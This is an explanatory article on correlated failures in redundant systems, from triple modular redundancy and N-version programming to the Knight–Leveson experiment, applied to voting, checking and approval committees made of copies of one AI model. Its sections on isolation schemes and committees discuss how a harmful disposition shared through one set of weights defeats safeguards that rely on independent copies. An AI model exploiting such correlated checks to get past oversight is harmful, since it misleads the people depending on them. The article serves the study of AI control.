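# Correlated failures across copies of one AI model and the record of N-version programming

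## Redundancy, voting and workers that share one model

Redundancy means giving a system more components than it needs, so that it keeps working when some of them fail. A nuclear plant has several emergency generators for this reason. But if whatever stops one generator tends to stop the others as well, the plant has little more protection than a single generator would give it. Engineers call such failures correlated, or dependent.

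In the 1970s computer scientists proposed N-version programming to protect critical software. Several teams would each write the whole program, and the finished programs would run side by side and vote on the output. The value of this method depends on whether people who work separately also make mistakes independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption statistically in the 1980s, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, and rejected it. The same issue now arises with large language models. Developers can run many separate copies of one model on a single job and count on some to catch or outvote the mistakes of others, even though two copies have far more in common than two programmers do.

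### Three units and a vote

The classic redundant design in computing is triplication. Three identical units receive the same input, and a voting circuit passes on whatever output at least two of them agree on. In *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability*, Lyons and Vanderkulk (1962) credited the idea to the mathematician John von Neumann and worked out how much more reliable it would make space and military computers that nobody could repair while they ran.

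Suppose that each unit fails with probability p, and that the failures are independent: when one unit fails, the probability that another fails stays exactly what it was. The vote then goes wrong if two units fail and the third works, or if all three fail. There are three possible pairs, each with probability p²(1−p), and the triple failure has probability p³. So

system failure rate = 3p²(1−p) + p³.

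If each unit fails independently once in 100 uses (p = 0.01), the probability that exactly two of the three fail is 3 × 0.0001 × 0.99 = 0.000297, and the probability that all three fail is 0.000001. The total is 0.000298, so the trio fails about once in 3,400 uses.

The gain from voting grows as the units become more reliable. For small p the formula is close to 3p², so making each unit ten times less likely to fail makes the trio about a hundred times less likely to fail. At p = 0.5 voting gains nothing, and above that the trio is less reliable than a single unit. Lyons and Vanderkulk therefore recommended triplicating small modules, which are individually reliable, instead of whole machines. They calculated that dividing a computer into 60 modules and triplicating each one would raise its chance of lasting through its mission from 37 to 95 per cent.

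This arithmetic assumes that the voter never fails and that the units fail independently. Lyons and Vanderkulk then dropped the perfect voter and found that most of the benefit remained if the voting circuits were good. They kept the assumption of independence, on which the result depends heavily. If each unit still fails once in 100 uses, but one in ten of those failures comes from a power surge that knocks out all three units at once, the surge alone brings the trio down once in 1,000 uses. Adding the remaining, unrelated failures gives a rate of about 0.00124, more than four times the figure under independence. More reliable units can't bring the rate below 0.001, because the surge would still knock out all three.

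### From worn parts to design mistakes

Triplication suits parts that wear out, because three circuits of the same design age at different rates and fail at different times. Independent failure is therefore a reasonable first guess.

By contrast, a program that fails on a particular input because of a design mistake will fail on that input every time until somebody removes the mistake, as Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) explained in *Modelling software design diversity*. Three identical copies will produce the same wrong output, and the voter will pass it on as unanimous. Once the first copy has failed, the others fail with probability 1, so the system's failure rate goes back up from 3p²(1−p) + p³ to p.

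The exception is mistakes that show up only under conditions that are hard to reproduce, such as a particular load on the machine or timing of other programs. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues call these "elusive" and the reproducible ones "solid" in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*. Returning to an earlier state and running the same program again can get past an elusive mistake, but a solid one requires a program with a different design.

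N-version programming was meant to supply the different designs. Liming Chen and Algirdas Avižienis, at the University of California, Los Angeles, set out the method in a 1978 conference paper. N teams receive the same specification, and each writes a complete program, called a version, without communicating with the other teams. All N versions then run on the same input, and the system uses the majority output. Littlewood and colleagues trace the underlying idea to Charles Babbage, who recommended having two computers do the same calculation when "computer" still meant a person who did calculations.

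Advocates of N-version programming hoped it would cut costs as well as improve reliability. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* quotes Avižienis's suggestion that combining versions that had not gone through the usual testing might do both. Other advocates wanted to test the versions against each other by running two of them on a huge number of inputs and looking only at the disagreements, which would avoid the expensive work of establishing the right answer for each input. According to Knight and Leveson, one proposal was for customers to order software by mail from hobbyist programmers. All these savings disappear if the versions tend to be wrong on the same inputs.

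Extending redundancy from hardware to software therefore requires an extra assumption about people. Engineers can appeal to the physics of wear to argue that hardware parts fail independently, but for software versions they have to assume that programmers who never speak to each other will make mistakes that affect unrelated inputs. Avižienis himself called a claim of this sort the "fundamental conjecture" of the approach. If versions failed fully independently, five that each fail once in 100 inputs would produce a wrong majority only about once in 100,000. But all the teams work from one specification, many of the programmers have had similar training, and some inputs may be harder for everybody.

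The assumption was easy to miss because the word "independent" was used loosely. Littlewood and colleagues complain that it sometimes describes teams that do not communicate and sometimes failures that are statistically unrelated. They distinguish differences in how people work, in the programs that result, and in which inputs those programs get wrong. Only the last of these protects the system. A project manager can keep the teams separate but cannot guarantee that their programs will differ or fail on different inputs.

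### Fault, failure and common cause

A *fault* is a mistake in a program's text or in a line of reasoning, and a *failure* is a wrong or missing output on a particular input. A fault can go unnoticed for years. For example, a billing program that divides by the number of days since the last payment contains a fault, but it fails only for a customer who paid today. Avižienis and colleagues use a third term, *error*, for the incorrect internal state that a fault produces and that may lead to a failure.

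In their reply, Knight and Leveson defend counting a missing output as a failure. They point out that otherwise anyone could make a program perfectly reliable by having it abort on every run.

A *coincident failure* happens when two or more components fail on the same input, whether or not their outputs or underlying faults match. On 29 February, for example, one program might miscount the days in the month while another rejects the date and stops. In a three-version system, these two failures leave the voter without a majority, which at least signals a problem. Matching wrong answers are worse because they outvote a correct third version.

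Even versions that fail independently will sometimes fail on the same input. If two versions each fail on one input in 100, both should fail on one in 10,000. Only a higher rate of joint failure is evidence of dependence.

The usual explanation for an excess is a *common cause*, something the components share that makes them fail together. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has had to take the idea seriously because the plants it regulates rely on redundant pumps and generators. The NRC's *Basis for the Treatment of Potential Common-Cause Failure* defines a common-cause failure as the failure of several redundant components, through a shared cause, during the period when the plant needs them. Modern reactor risk assessments use this definition. An American reactor safety study of 1975 had already listed common properties, processes, environments and external events as possible causes.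 The NRC adds that many of these causes, such as poor maintenance, lie in the organisation around the equipment, so an inspector who looked only at the generators would not find them. Separately written programs might fail together because of an ambiguous specification or a misleading textbook, while the obvious candidate for a common cause among copies of a language model is the model itself.

### What makes two runs copies

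A language model computes with billions of numbers called *weights*. Training sets their values, which stay fixed while people use the model. The *context* is the text available to one run of the model: its instructions, any documents it has received, and whatever it has written so far. The model uses the weights and the context to calculate a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of one. The software picks a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the context and repeats. This random picking is called *sampling*, and a setting called *temperature* controls how random it is. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even, and at temperature 0 the software always picks the most probable token. Commercial services can still give different answers to the same prompt at temperature 0. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an essay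 from the AI company Thinking Machines, attributes most of this variation to servers that process requests in batches. The batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which changes the rounding.

Two runs are copies if they use the same weights and each has its own context. People talking to the same model at the same time are therefore talking to copies. Willison (2024) quotes Jason Clinton of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, as saying that every server running a given Claude model loads the same file, which never changes. Apart from small effects such as rounding, copies can differ only in what they have read and in the random results of sampling.

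This puts copies of a model between the two older cases. An ordinary program with a solid fault fails on the same input every time. A model may answer a question wrongly on one run and correctly on the next, so its probability of failing can be anywhere from 0 to 1, depending on the question. A fresh run is likely to help if the wrong answer came from an unlucky draw, but if the probability of failing is close to 1, it is about as useful as a second copy of the faulty billing program. We can't tell from the definitions how many of the questions in a real job are of each kind.

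### One question in several contexts

An *isolation scheme* divides a task among several model runs, called workers, and limits what each can see of the others' work. Suppose a town asks whether an old bridge can carry a 40-tonne lorry. A coordinating run splits the question into three. Worker A receives the drawings and estimates the greatest load the weakest beam can bear. Worker B receives the bridge's dimensions and the lorry's axle weights, and calculates the load the lorry would put on that beam. Worker C receives the building code and looks up the required safety margin. The workers never see each other's text. The coordinator combines the three results and answers the town.

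The separation prevents a slip in A's notes from misleading B, but splitting the question does not by itself make the answer more reliable. The final answer needs all three results, so if each is independently wrong once in 100 times, at least one is wrong about three times in 100. Independence starts to matter when the designer expects one copy to make up for another's errors, which the designer can arrange in three different ways.

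**Copies vote on the same question.** The coordinator gives B's calculation to three fresh runs and takes the majority answer. This is triplication again, and the 1962 formula applies if the three runs fail independently on that calculation. Failures that only look unrelated across a large mix of easy and hard questions do not meet that condition.

**One copy checks another.** The coordinator gives B's finished calculation to a new run and asks it to look for mistakes. A wrong answer reaches the town only if B makes a mistake and the checker misses it. If B is wrong once in 100 times and the checker misses one mistake in ten, multiplication gives one undetected mistake in 1,000. This is correct only if the checker misses one in ten of the mistakes B actually makes. A checker that catches nine out of ten planted arithmetic slips may do much worse against a wrong idea about how axle loads spread,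 if it would have used the same idea itself. The triplication formula doesn't apply here, because the checker sees B's answer as well as the question.

**Harm requires several copies to go wrong at once.** The town might open the bridge to lorries only if three copies approve, one after reading the drawings, one after reading the strain gauges and one after reading the inspection records. If each copy would wrongly approve an unsafe bridge one time in 100, and their errors were independent, all three would do so one time in a million. Designers can apply the same reasoning to deliberate misbehaviour by giving each worker so little information or authority that none could carry out a harmful plan alone. The relevant probability is then the chance that a worker will act on a harmful disposition, a stable tendency carried in the model's weights, rather than the chance of a slip. Cubing that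 probability treats the three workers as independent draws, although they all run on the same weights.

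## Probability theory: why separate work does not give independent failures

Programmers who work in complete isolation will still tend to write programs that fail on the same inputs if some inputs are harder than others. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) proved this at NASA in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, a year before Knight and Leveson published an experiment that found more joint failures than independence would predict. The proof is short, and it applies even better to copies of a language model than to programmers.

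### Hard inputs and easy inputs

Eckhardt and Lee imagine the population of all programs that people might write from one specification. A project that develops versions separately draws them at random from this population, and no draw affects another. The difficulty function θ(x) is the proportion of the population that fails on input x. For example, if 30 per cent of programmers would forget that the year 1900 had no 29 February, θ is 0.3 for an input that depends on that date. An ambiguous specification or a misleading textbook raises θ on the inputs it affects.

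On any single input, separate development delivers what its advocates hoped for. Two randomly drawn programs both fail on x with probability θ(x) × θ(x), so the failure of one tells us nothing about the other. But the system will meet many inputs, and we usually don't know whether the next one will be easy or hard. To get the system's failure rate we have to average over inputs, weighting each by how often it turns up. If E[ ] stands for this average, a single program fails at the rate μ = E[θ], and a pair fails together at the rate

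P(both fail) = E[θ²] = μ² + Var(θ).

Var(θ) is the variance, the average squared distance between θ(x) and μ. The second equality is the standard formula for a variance, rearranged. If failures were independent, the result would be μ² alone. Since a variance is never negative, the pair can't do better on average than a pair that fails independently, and it does as well only if θ is the same for every input that occurs in use. Eckhardt and Lee thought a constant θ unlikely in most applications.

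The extra term appears because when one program fails, the input is more likely to be a hard one, which raises the chance that the other program fails on it too. Littlewood and colleagues give an invented example with five possible inputs. Every program handles the first, which makes up 99 per cent of use. The other four are rare, and they cause 10, 60, 70 and 30 per cent of programs to fail. A randomly chosen program then fails 0.58 per cent of the time. If failures were independent, a pair would fail together about once in 30,000 uses, but the true average is about once in 270. Once the first program has failed, the chance that the second fails rises from 0.58 per cent to about 64 per cent, because the failure has ruled out the one easy input.

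The same averaging gives the failure rate of N versions with a majority vote. Let N be odd and let m = (N+1)/2 be the smallest majority. Then

P(majority fails) = E[ Σ C(N,k) θᵏ (1−θ)ᴺ⁻ᵏ ], summing from k = m to k = N,

where C(N,k) is the number of ways to choose k versions out of N. For three versions this comes to E[3θ² − 2θ³]. It is the triplication formula again, but applied to each input separately and averaged afterwards. People who assume independence average first: they put the overall failure rate μ into the formula, which amounts to assuming that every input is equally hard.

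That mistake can be very large even for reliable programs. Eckhardt and Lee had no measurements of θ, so they made up a population that they considered realistic. In it, about 99 per cent of inputs cause no program to fail, and even the hardest input causes only one program in ten to fail. A single program fails about twice in 10,000 uses. A vote among five programs reduces the failure rate about a hundredfold, but if failures were independent, the reduction would be more than 100,000-fold. Getting below one failure in a billion uses would take 17 versions, instead of the five that would be enough under independence. Rare failures are not necessarily independent, because the dependence comes from how unevenly they are spread across the inputs.

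### Drawing from two populations

Eckhardt and Lee's programs all come from one population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, allowed the two members of a pair to come from different ones, for instance from teams that have to use different programming languages or testing methods. This is forced diversity. Each population has its own difficulty function, and the pair fails together at the rate

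P(both fail) = E[θ_A θ_B] = μ_A μ_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance replaces the variance. It is positive if inputs that are hard for A tend to be hard for B too, and negative if they tend to be easy for B. When it is negative, the pair fails together less often than independence predicts.

Suppose that half of all inputs involve dates and half involve money. Method A produces programs that fail on 18 per cent of date inputs and 2 per cent of money inputs, and method B's rates are reversed. Programs from either method fail on 10 per cent of all inputs, so if failures were independent, any two programs would fail together on 1 per cent. In fact, two A programs fail together on 1.64 per cent of inputs, while an A program and a B program fail together on 0.36 per cent, since their joint failure rate is 0.18 × 0.02 for both kinds of input.

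Few real methods will complement each other this well, but mixing is useful even when the covariance is positive. The joint failure rate of a mixed pair is never higher than the average of the rates for a pair of A's and a pair of B's, because the difference is half the average of (θ_A − θ_B)², which can't be negative. But a mixed pair can still fail together more often than two A's if B is worse than A. If A fails on 2 per cent of every kind of input and B on 10 per cent, two A's fail together once in 2,500 uses and a mixed pair once in 500.

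These results apply to a 1-out-of-2 system, a pair that fails only when both members fail, and don't carry over to majority votes. Littlewood and colleagues point out that three different methods can produce a worse voting trio than one method used three times. Suppose every program written with method A or B fails on 1 per cent of inputs, every program written with B or C fails on another 1 per cent, and every program written with A or C fails on a third 1 per cent. Each program then fails on 2 per cent of inputs. A vote among one program from each method fails on all 3 per cent, since two of the three are wrong each time, while a vote among three A programs fails on only 2 per cent. Littlewood and Miller found no simple rule for choosing the best trio.

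Only measurement can show whether any real pair of programs has a negative covariance. Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, found negative covariance in some pairs of one human-written and one AI-written program. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports the weaker effect we expect from the mathematics, that programs from different models fail together less than programs from the same model.

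### Copies as draws from one population

Several copies of a model given the same prompt closely match Eckhardt and Lee's assumptions, because each run samples its tokens afresh and is therefore a random draw. Real teams of programmers match them less closely, since they may hear about each other's problems or receive the same correction to the specification. For copies of a model, θ(x) is the model's error rate on x, the proportion of runs that get it wrong.

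Here x has to mean everything the copies read, including any material they share. If three copies all work from a summary with a wrong figure in it, the figure is part of x, and θ(x) may be close to 1.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, checked whether repeated runs behave like this. They used records of a small Llama model from Meta answering 500 mathematics problems in five separate sessions, with 256 attempts at each problem per session. The model's success rate on a given problem hardly changed from session to session. After they allowed for the problem's difficulty, the remaining correlation between attempts was about 0.0007. Difficulty varied enormously, however. In records from larger Llama 3 models, differences between problems alone produced correlations of 0.41 to 0.61 between attempts at the same problem. These are old models, and current ones would find most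 of the problems easy. But the near-zero figure follows from the way sampling works, so there is no reason to expect newer models to differ on that point.

Copies of a model differ from programs in two ways that affect how the theory applies. First, a software project draws its versions once and keeps them. The formulas give the average over many such projects, and a particular pair may do better than that average. Eckhardt and Lee mention two programs whose failures never overlap. Someone who uses a model draws new runs for every question, so their results over many questions approach the average. Second, θ, the difficulty of an input, can be measured for a model. Anyone who knows the right answer can run the prompt 100 times and count the errors, whereas measuring θ for human programmers would require a great many teams.

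At zero randomness, the model gives the same answer every time, apart from rounding effects. Then θ(x) is either 0 or 1, so θ² equals θ, and two copies fail together at the rate E[θ²] = E[θ] = μ, which is the failure rate of one copy. Voting among three or 3,000 copies doesn't lower that rate, just as it wouldn't for identical programs with a design mistake.

With sampling on, θ can take any value in between, and how much repetition helps depends on which values it takes. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, show how uneven these values can be. They varied the names and numbers in school arithmetic problems to produce around 100,000 versions of each. One problem is to find how many of a juggler's golf balls are blue. About 82 per cent of the failures of gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, came from versions in which the blue fraction was 2/7. In one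 of them the model correctly worked out that there were 84 golf balls but then gave 2/7 of 84 as 12 instead of 24. Small models from Alibaba and Google also had weak spots, where a single value accounted for more than 80 per cent of failures on a problem. When Kim and colleagues took the majority of several answers, the scattered errors dropped out and the remaining failures were even more concentrated.

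### Three models that are wrong 10 per cent of the time

We therefore can't tell from an overall error rate whether voting will help. Three models could each answer 10 per cent of questions wrongly, but with the errors spread differently.

The first has **even errors**, with θ = 0.1 on every question. This is the only case in which copies fail independently, and a vote among three copies is wrong 2.8 per cent of the time.

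Another model has a blind spot: it always gets the same 5 per cent of questions wrong, perhaps because it has learned a false rule. On the rest, it errs at random with probability θ = 0.0526. Voting removes most of the random errors but none of the blind-spot errors, so three votes reduce the error rate to 5.8 per cent, and more votes cannot bring it below 5 per cent.

The last has a **wrong leaning**. On 15 per cent of questions it gives a wrong answer more often than not (θ = 0.6), and on the rest it is nearly always right (θ = 0.0118). Three votes give an error rate of 9.8 per cent, barely below the 10 per cent for one run, and five votes raise it to 10.2 per cent.

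| Model | One run | Three votes | Five votes | As votes increase without limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even errors | 10% | 2.8% | 0.9% | 0% |
| Blind spot | 10% | 5.8% | 5.1% | 5% |
| Wrong leaning | 10% | 9.8% | 10.2% | 15% |

To see why more votes can hurt, think about adding two votes to an existing set. They change the result only when the existing votes are split by a single vote and both new ones go to the losing side. If θ is below ½, the new votes are more likely to rescue a wrong majority than to overturn a right one. If θ is above ½, the reverse is true. The exact change in the error rate when N votes become N+2 is

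C(N,k) × [θ(1−θ)]ᵏ⁺¹ × (2θ−1), with k = (N−1)/2,

which is negative for θ < ½ and positive for θ > ½.

For the model with a wrong leaning, going from one vote to three removes 0.96 percentage points of error on the easy questions and adds 0.72 on the hard ones, so total error falls slightly. Almost no error then remains on the easy questions. Going from three votes to five removes only another 0.03 points there and adds 0.52 on the hard ones, so three is the best number of votes. As the number of votes keeps growing, the model ends up wrong on every question where it leans the wrong way, and its error rate approaches 15 per cent.

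Eckhardt and Lee derived the general rule that, as N grows, the failure rate tends towards the share of inputs on which θ is above ½, plus half the share on which it is exactly ½. If θ never exceeds ½, a vote is on average at least as good as a single version, and adding versions can't make it worse. If θ exceeds ½ on some inputs, an intermediate N may be best. In one of their invented populations, the best N was seven.

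All this assumes that only the vote can pick out the right answer. If the questions are programming tasks with a thorough set of tests, one correct attempt out of n is enough, and the failure rate is E[θⁿ]. With ten attempts, the model with a wrong leaning fails on only about 0.09 per cent of questions, because even on its hard questions 40 per cent of attempts are right. The model with a blind spot still fails on 5 per cent. The model with a wrong leaning therefore gains much more from a good test than the blind-spot model does, although it gains less from voting.

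### The effective number of votes

Researchers often summarise the dependence between runs in one number, the correlation

ρ = Var(θ) / (μ(1−μ)).

It measures how strongly one run's being wrong goes with another's being wrong on the same question. It is 0 if θ is constant and 1 if θ is always 0 or 1. From it they calculate an effective number of votes for n runs:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n−1)ρ).

The formula comes from survey statistics. A pollster learns less about diet from interviewing five members of one household than from interviewing five strangers, because people who live together tend to eat the same things. Similarly, n runs on one question give overlapping information about the model's overall error rate. The effective number never exceeds 1/ρ, however large n becomes. *Model Capability Dominates* (Nitarach, 2026) gives the example of eight attempts with ρ = 0.3, which count as 2.6 votes.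 At the same correlation, a million attempts would count as 3.3.

For real models, the effective number of independent judgments can be close to one. Zhang and Martinez (2025, *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*) had seven open models judge whether a proposed answer agreed with a reference answer, ten times for each item. On the part of the test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the correlations among repeated judgments ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten judgments were worth 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

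This is compatible with Bay and Yearick's near-zero correlation because the two studies hold different things fixed. Bay and Yearick compare repeated runs on one problem after accounting for its difficulty. Zhang and Martinez control only for whether the right verdict on an item is yes or no, and items with the same right verdict can still differ greatly in difficulty. Their own statistical model, like Eckhardt and Lee's, gives each item its own error rate and treats repeated judgments as independent once that rate is fixed.

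As Bay and Yearick point out, the formula for the "effective number of votes" is exact for one purpose, estimating an average success rate from the fraction of attempts that succeed. The name is unfortunate, because the number doesn't measure how well a vote works. Among the imaginary models, the one with a blind spot has ρ = 0.47 and the one with a wrong leaning has ρ = 0.49, so three runs of either count as about 1.5 votes. Yet a three-way vote removes more than two-fifths of the blind-spot model's errors and hardly any of the other's. The effect of a vote depends heavily on whether θ is above or below ½, which can't be determined from ρ.

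ρ also depends on the mix of questions, not only on the model. Adding many easy questions to a test will change ρ even though the model is the same. On any one question, the runs are independent and each counts as a full sample. But if θ is 0.6 on that question, a majority vote over a thousand runs will almost always give the wrong answer.

Finally, ρ depends only on whether answers are right or wrong, not on whether the wrong ones agree with each other. On a question with many possible answers, the right one can be the most common even if it appears in only 30 per cent of runs, as long as the errors are spread across different answers. This happens often in practice. In Bay and Yearick's records, the small Llama model was right more than half the time on only 20 per cent of the problems, but its most common answer was right on 45 per cent.

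The formula is still a reasonable warning against treating 100 runs on one question as 100 pieces of evidence about a model. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) also applies it to panels of different models. The paper includes a version that allows some pairs of judges to be more alike than others, which divides the number of judges by the largest eigenvalue of their correlation matrix. This version also does not show whether the judges' chance of being right is above or below ½.

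### When every step has to be right

The runs so far have all answered the same question, but workers in an isolation scheme usually answer different ones, and the job succeeds only if every answer is correct, as with the three parts of the bridge question. Correlation between the workers' failures makes such a job more likely to succeed.

Take two steps, A and B, with error rates μ_A and μ_B. If either answer were enough by itself, as in a 1-out-of-2 system, the failure rate would be P(both fail). If both answers are necessary, the failure rate is

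P(at least one fails) = μ_A + μ_B − P(both fail).

The failure rates of the redundant pair and the chain add up to μ_A + μ_B, because the joint term cancels. So if each step's error rate is fixed, any correlation that raises the pair's failure rate lowers the chain's by the same amount. If each step fails 5 per cent of the time and the failures are independent, the redundant pair fails 0.25 per cent of the time and the chain 9.75 per cent. If the steps always fail together, both arrangements fail 5 per cent of the time.

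The effect grows with the length of the chain. Ten steps, each with a 5 per cent error rate, all succeed 0.95¹⁰ = 60 per cent of the time if they are independent, and 95 per cent of the time if they are perfectly dependent. The lowest possible figure is 50 per cent, which occurs when no two steps ever fail on the same job. Coinciding errors hurt a redundant system because it needs one component to be right when another is wrong. They help a chain because a single error is enough to make a job fail, so the same number of errors spoils fewer jobs when several fall on the same one.

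A designer shouldn't count on getting 95 per cent, though. The steps fail together only if something about the job makes all of them harder at once. For example, if the town wrote "tons" where it meant tonnes, every worker who used the figure would be wrong. But looking up a safety margin and calculating the strength of a beam are different tasks, and using the same weights for both is no reason to expect mistakes on the same bridges. If the steps have little in common, the success rate will be nearer 60 per cent.

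Correlation also changes how errors are distributed across jobs. Consider 100 jobs of ten steps each, with 50 wrong steps in total. If the errors are independent, about 60 jobs have no errors, 32 have one wrong step, 7 have two and 1 has more. If the errors within each job are perfectly dependent, 95 jobs have no errors and the other 5 are wrong at every step. The average is 0.5 errors per job in both cases, but the variance is ten times as large when the errors are dependent. A job with one wrong step often contains a clue, such as a load that doesn't fit the rest of the calculation, but when all ten steps rest on the same misunderstanding, they may be perfectly consistent with each other. Rare total breakdowns can also do more harm than the same number of scattered errors, for instance if an organisation can repair one faulty step in a day but has no plan for losing everything at once.

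Many designs combine chains with redundancy. Suppose the ten steps are unrelated and the designer adds a three-way vote to each. If the three votes were independent, the error rate of a step would fall from 5 to 0.73 per cent, and the whole chain would succeed 93 per cent of the time instead of 60. If the three copies always give the same answer, voting has no benefit and the chain's success rate stays at 60 per cent. Correlation between different steps would not lower the chain's success rate.

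Correlation makes it more likely that every step in a chain succeeds, which is harmful when "success" is something the designer wants to prevent. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) studies committees that approve or reject proposals. Correlation raises the chance that all the members approve, which helps if the proposal is good but undermines the protection of a unanimity rule if it is bad. As the correlation approaches 1, a committee of any fixed size acts like a single member, however many approvals it requires.

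The three copies that have to approve the bridge are a committee of this kind. Each wrongly approves one unsafe bridge in 100, so if their errors were independent, all three would approve one in a million. If instead the errors all come from the 2 per cent of unsafe bridges that have some deceptive kind of corrosion, and each copy independently approves half of those, the individual error rate is still one in 100, but all three copies approve 0.02 × 0.5³ of unsafe bridges, or one in 400. The best hope of lowering that rate is that the copies read different records. Corrosion that doesn't appear in the drawings may show up in the strain gauge readings, in which case the difficulty functions differ and Littlewood and Miller's covariance applies.

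Different records help less if the uncertainty is about the model itself. Littlewood and Miller noticed that inputs and programs play interchangeable roles in the mathematics. A failure makes it more likely that the input is hard, and so that other programs will fail on it. It also makes it more likely that the program is bad, and so that it will fail on other inputs. For example, a training process might give one model in 100 a harmful disposition that it acts on whatever it is reading, while the other models never act harmfully. Before anyone has tested the model, each of the three workers has a one in 100 chance of acting harmfully. The chance that all three will do so is also one in 100, because they share one set of weights.

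## The Knight–Leveson experiment

Eckhardt and Lee's proof could not show how much more often real programs fail together than independence predicts, because nobody had measured how difficulty varies for real programmers. John Knight, at the University of Virginia, and Nancy Leveson, at the University of California, Irvine, designed an experiment to test independence statistically. They mention that Kelly and Avižienis had found 21 related faults in an earlier set of programs, and that J. R. Taylor had reported common faults in about half of Europe's redundant software systems. But those projects had not been designed to test independence, so they allowed no statistical conclusion.

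### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

The two researchers gave the same specification to students in advanced computer science classes at their universities. Nine students in Virginia and 18 in Irvine each wrote a complete program in Pascal. Most had less than a year of programming experience outside their degrees, though two had more than five years.

The program had to decide whether an imaginary anti-missile system should launch an interceptor. Its input was a set of up to 100 radar echoes, each recorded as a point on a plane, along with settings that varied between inputs. It had to check 15 "launch interceptor conditions", for instance whether any three consecutive points were too spread out to fit inside a circle of a given radius, and then combine the results according to rules in the input. The output consisted of 241 true-or-false values: a 15-by-15 table, a list of 15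 and the launch decision.

The students knew the purpose of the experiment and were told not to discuss the work with each other. They could use any textbook, since two companies writing the same program might also consult the same book. They sent questions about the specification by e-mail, and if a question exposed a general flaw, everyone received the answer. They asked few questions, partly because Knight and Leveson had removed ambiguities found when the Research Triangle Institute used the same problem in a smaller experiment. The programs in that experiment had also disagreed because of tiny rounding differences, so the students had to make every comparison of real numbers with a supplied function that compared only the first six significant digits.

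Each student received 15 sample inputs with the correct outputs. Each finished program then had to pass an acceptance test of 200 random inputs, with a different set for each program. Using the same set for all of them might have removed the same faults from every program and hidden some of the dependence that the experiment was meant to detect. The test could catch only fairly frequent failures. A program that fails once in 100 inputs has a 13 per cent chance of passing 200 of them, and one that fails once in 10,000 has a 98 per cent chance.

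Between May and September 1984, fifteen computers ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs. A 28th program, which had already been through several million test cases, supplied the reference answers. A program failed on an input if any of its 241 output values differed from the reference or if it crashed. The inputs represented unusual radar events. If such an event occurred every ten minutes, a million of them would represent about 20 years of use.

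### Testing for independence

Most of the 27 versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9 per cent of the inputs. The average failure rate was about 0.0007, or once in 1,400 inputs, and the worst was 0.0097. But at least two versions failed on 1,255 of the same inputs, and eight failed on two of those.

Knight and Leveson calculated how much overlap to expect if the failures were independent. Let p₁ to p₂₇ be the failure rates of the 27 versions. Under independence, the probability that no version fails on a random input is the product

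P₀ = (1−p₁)(1−p₂)…(1−p₂₇).

With the observed failure rates, this is 0.981165. For exactly one failure, take each version in turn, multiply its failure rate by the probability that all the others succeed, and add up the results:

P₁ = p₁P₀/(1−p₁) + p₂P₀/(1−p₂) + … + p₂₇P₀/(1−p₂₇).

This is 0.018708. The only remaining possibility is that two or more versions fail, which has probability

Pmore = 1 − P₀ − P₁ = 0.000127.

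Independence therefore predicts about 127 such inputs in a million, and the observed number was ten times as large.

To check that chance could not explain the difference, they compared it with the normal amount of random variation. If n is the number of inputs and K the number on which two or more versions fail, then

z = (K − nPmore) / √(nPmore(1−Pmore))

measures the gap in standard deviations. One standard deviation here is about 11 inputs. Any z above 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99 per cent level, and they obtained 100.51. (That value corresponds to an expected count of 126. The failure counts in the paper give 127, as does an independent calculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a blog post.) The formula relies on an approximation that can be poor for very rare events, but as Shape of Code notes, the gap is so large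 that this makes no difference.

The tenfold excess understates how strongly the failures clustered, as the full distribution shows:

| Versions failing on the same input | Inputs expected under independence | Inputs observed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 981,165 | 983,539 |
| One | 18,708 | 15,206 |
| Two | 126 | 551 |
| Three | 0.45 | 343 |
| Four or more | 0.001 | 361 |

If the versions failed independently, three or more would fail together on about one in two million inputs. In the experiment, this happened on 704 of one million inputs. The experiment also had slightly more inputs with no failures than independence would predict, because the same number of failures fell on fewer inputs.

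An average pair of versions failed together on about 13 inputs in a million, while independence predicts 0.36. If one version had failed, the chance that another randomly chosen version had failed too was about 1.8 per cent, up from 0.07 per cent. The other version was still right about 98 per cent of the time, so voting could still help even though the experiment decisively rejected independence.

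The shared failures crossed between the two universities, which is strong evidence against a local cause, such as students at one university having learned from the same lecturers. Version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and version 20, from Irvine, failed on all of them. If the two had failed independently, the expected number of shared failures would have been 0.3. Version 7, also from Virginia, failed on 71 inputs, and two Irvine versions failed on all 71 as well. In a preliminary analysis, Knight and Leveson found that every shared fault involved both universities. Students on opposite coasts may still have learned geometry and programming in much the same way.

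### The same fault, and different faults

The researchers found 45 faults in the 27 programs, and about half of them involved more than one program. Many of the unique faults were ordinary slips. One student typed y[i] instead of y[j], which caused 1,297 failures. The shared faults tended to be more obscure.

One of these mistakes was in comparing angles. Some conditions require the program to calculate the angle formed by three radar points and compare it with a limit. Four students compared the cosines of the angles instead. This is valid in exact arithmetic, but the supplied comparison function used only six digits, and near 180 degrees the cosine hardly changes as the angle does. For example, angles of 3.1410 and 3.1413 radians both have a cosine of −1 to six digits, so a program that compares cosines treats them as equal. Knight and Leveson attributed the mistake to a poor understanding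 of numerical analysis.

Another shared fault was a missed case in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can check this by choosing one point as the corner and measuring the angle between the directions to the other two. If the points lie on a line, the angle is zero when the other two are on the same side of the corner and 180 degrees when they are on opposite sides. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case.

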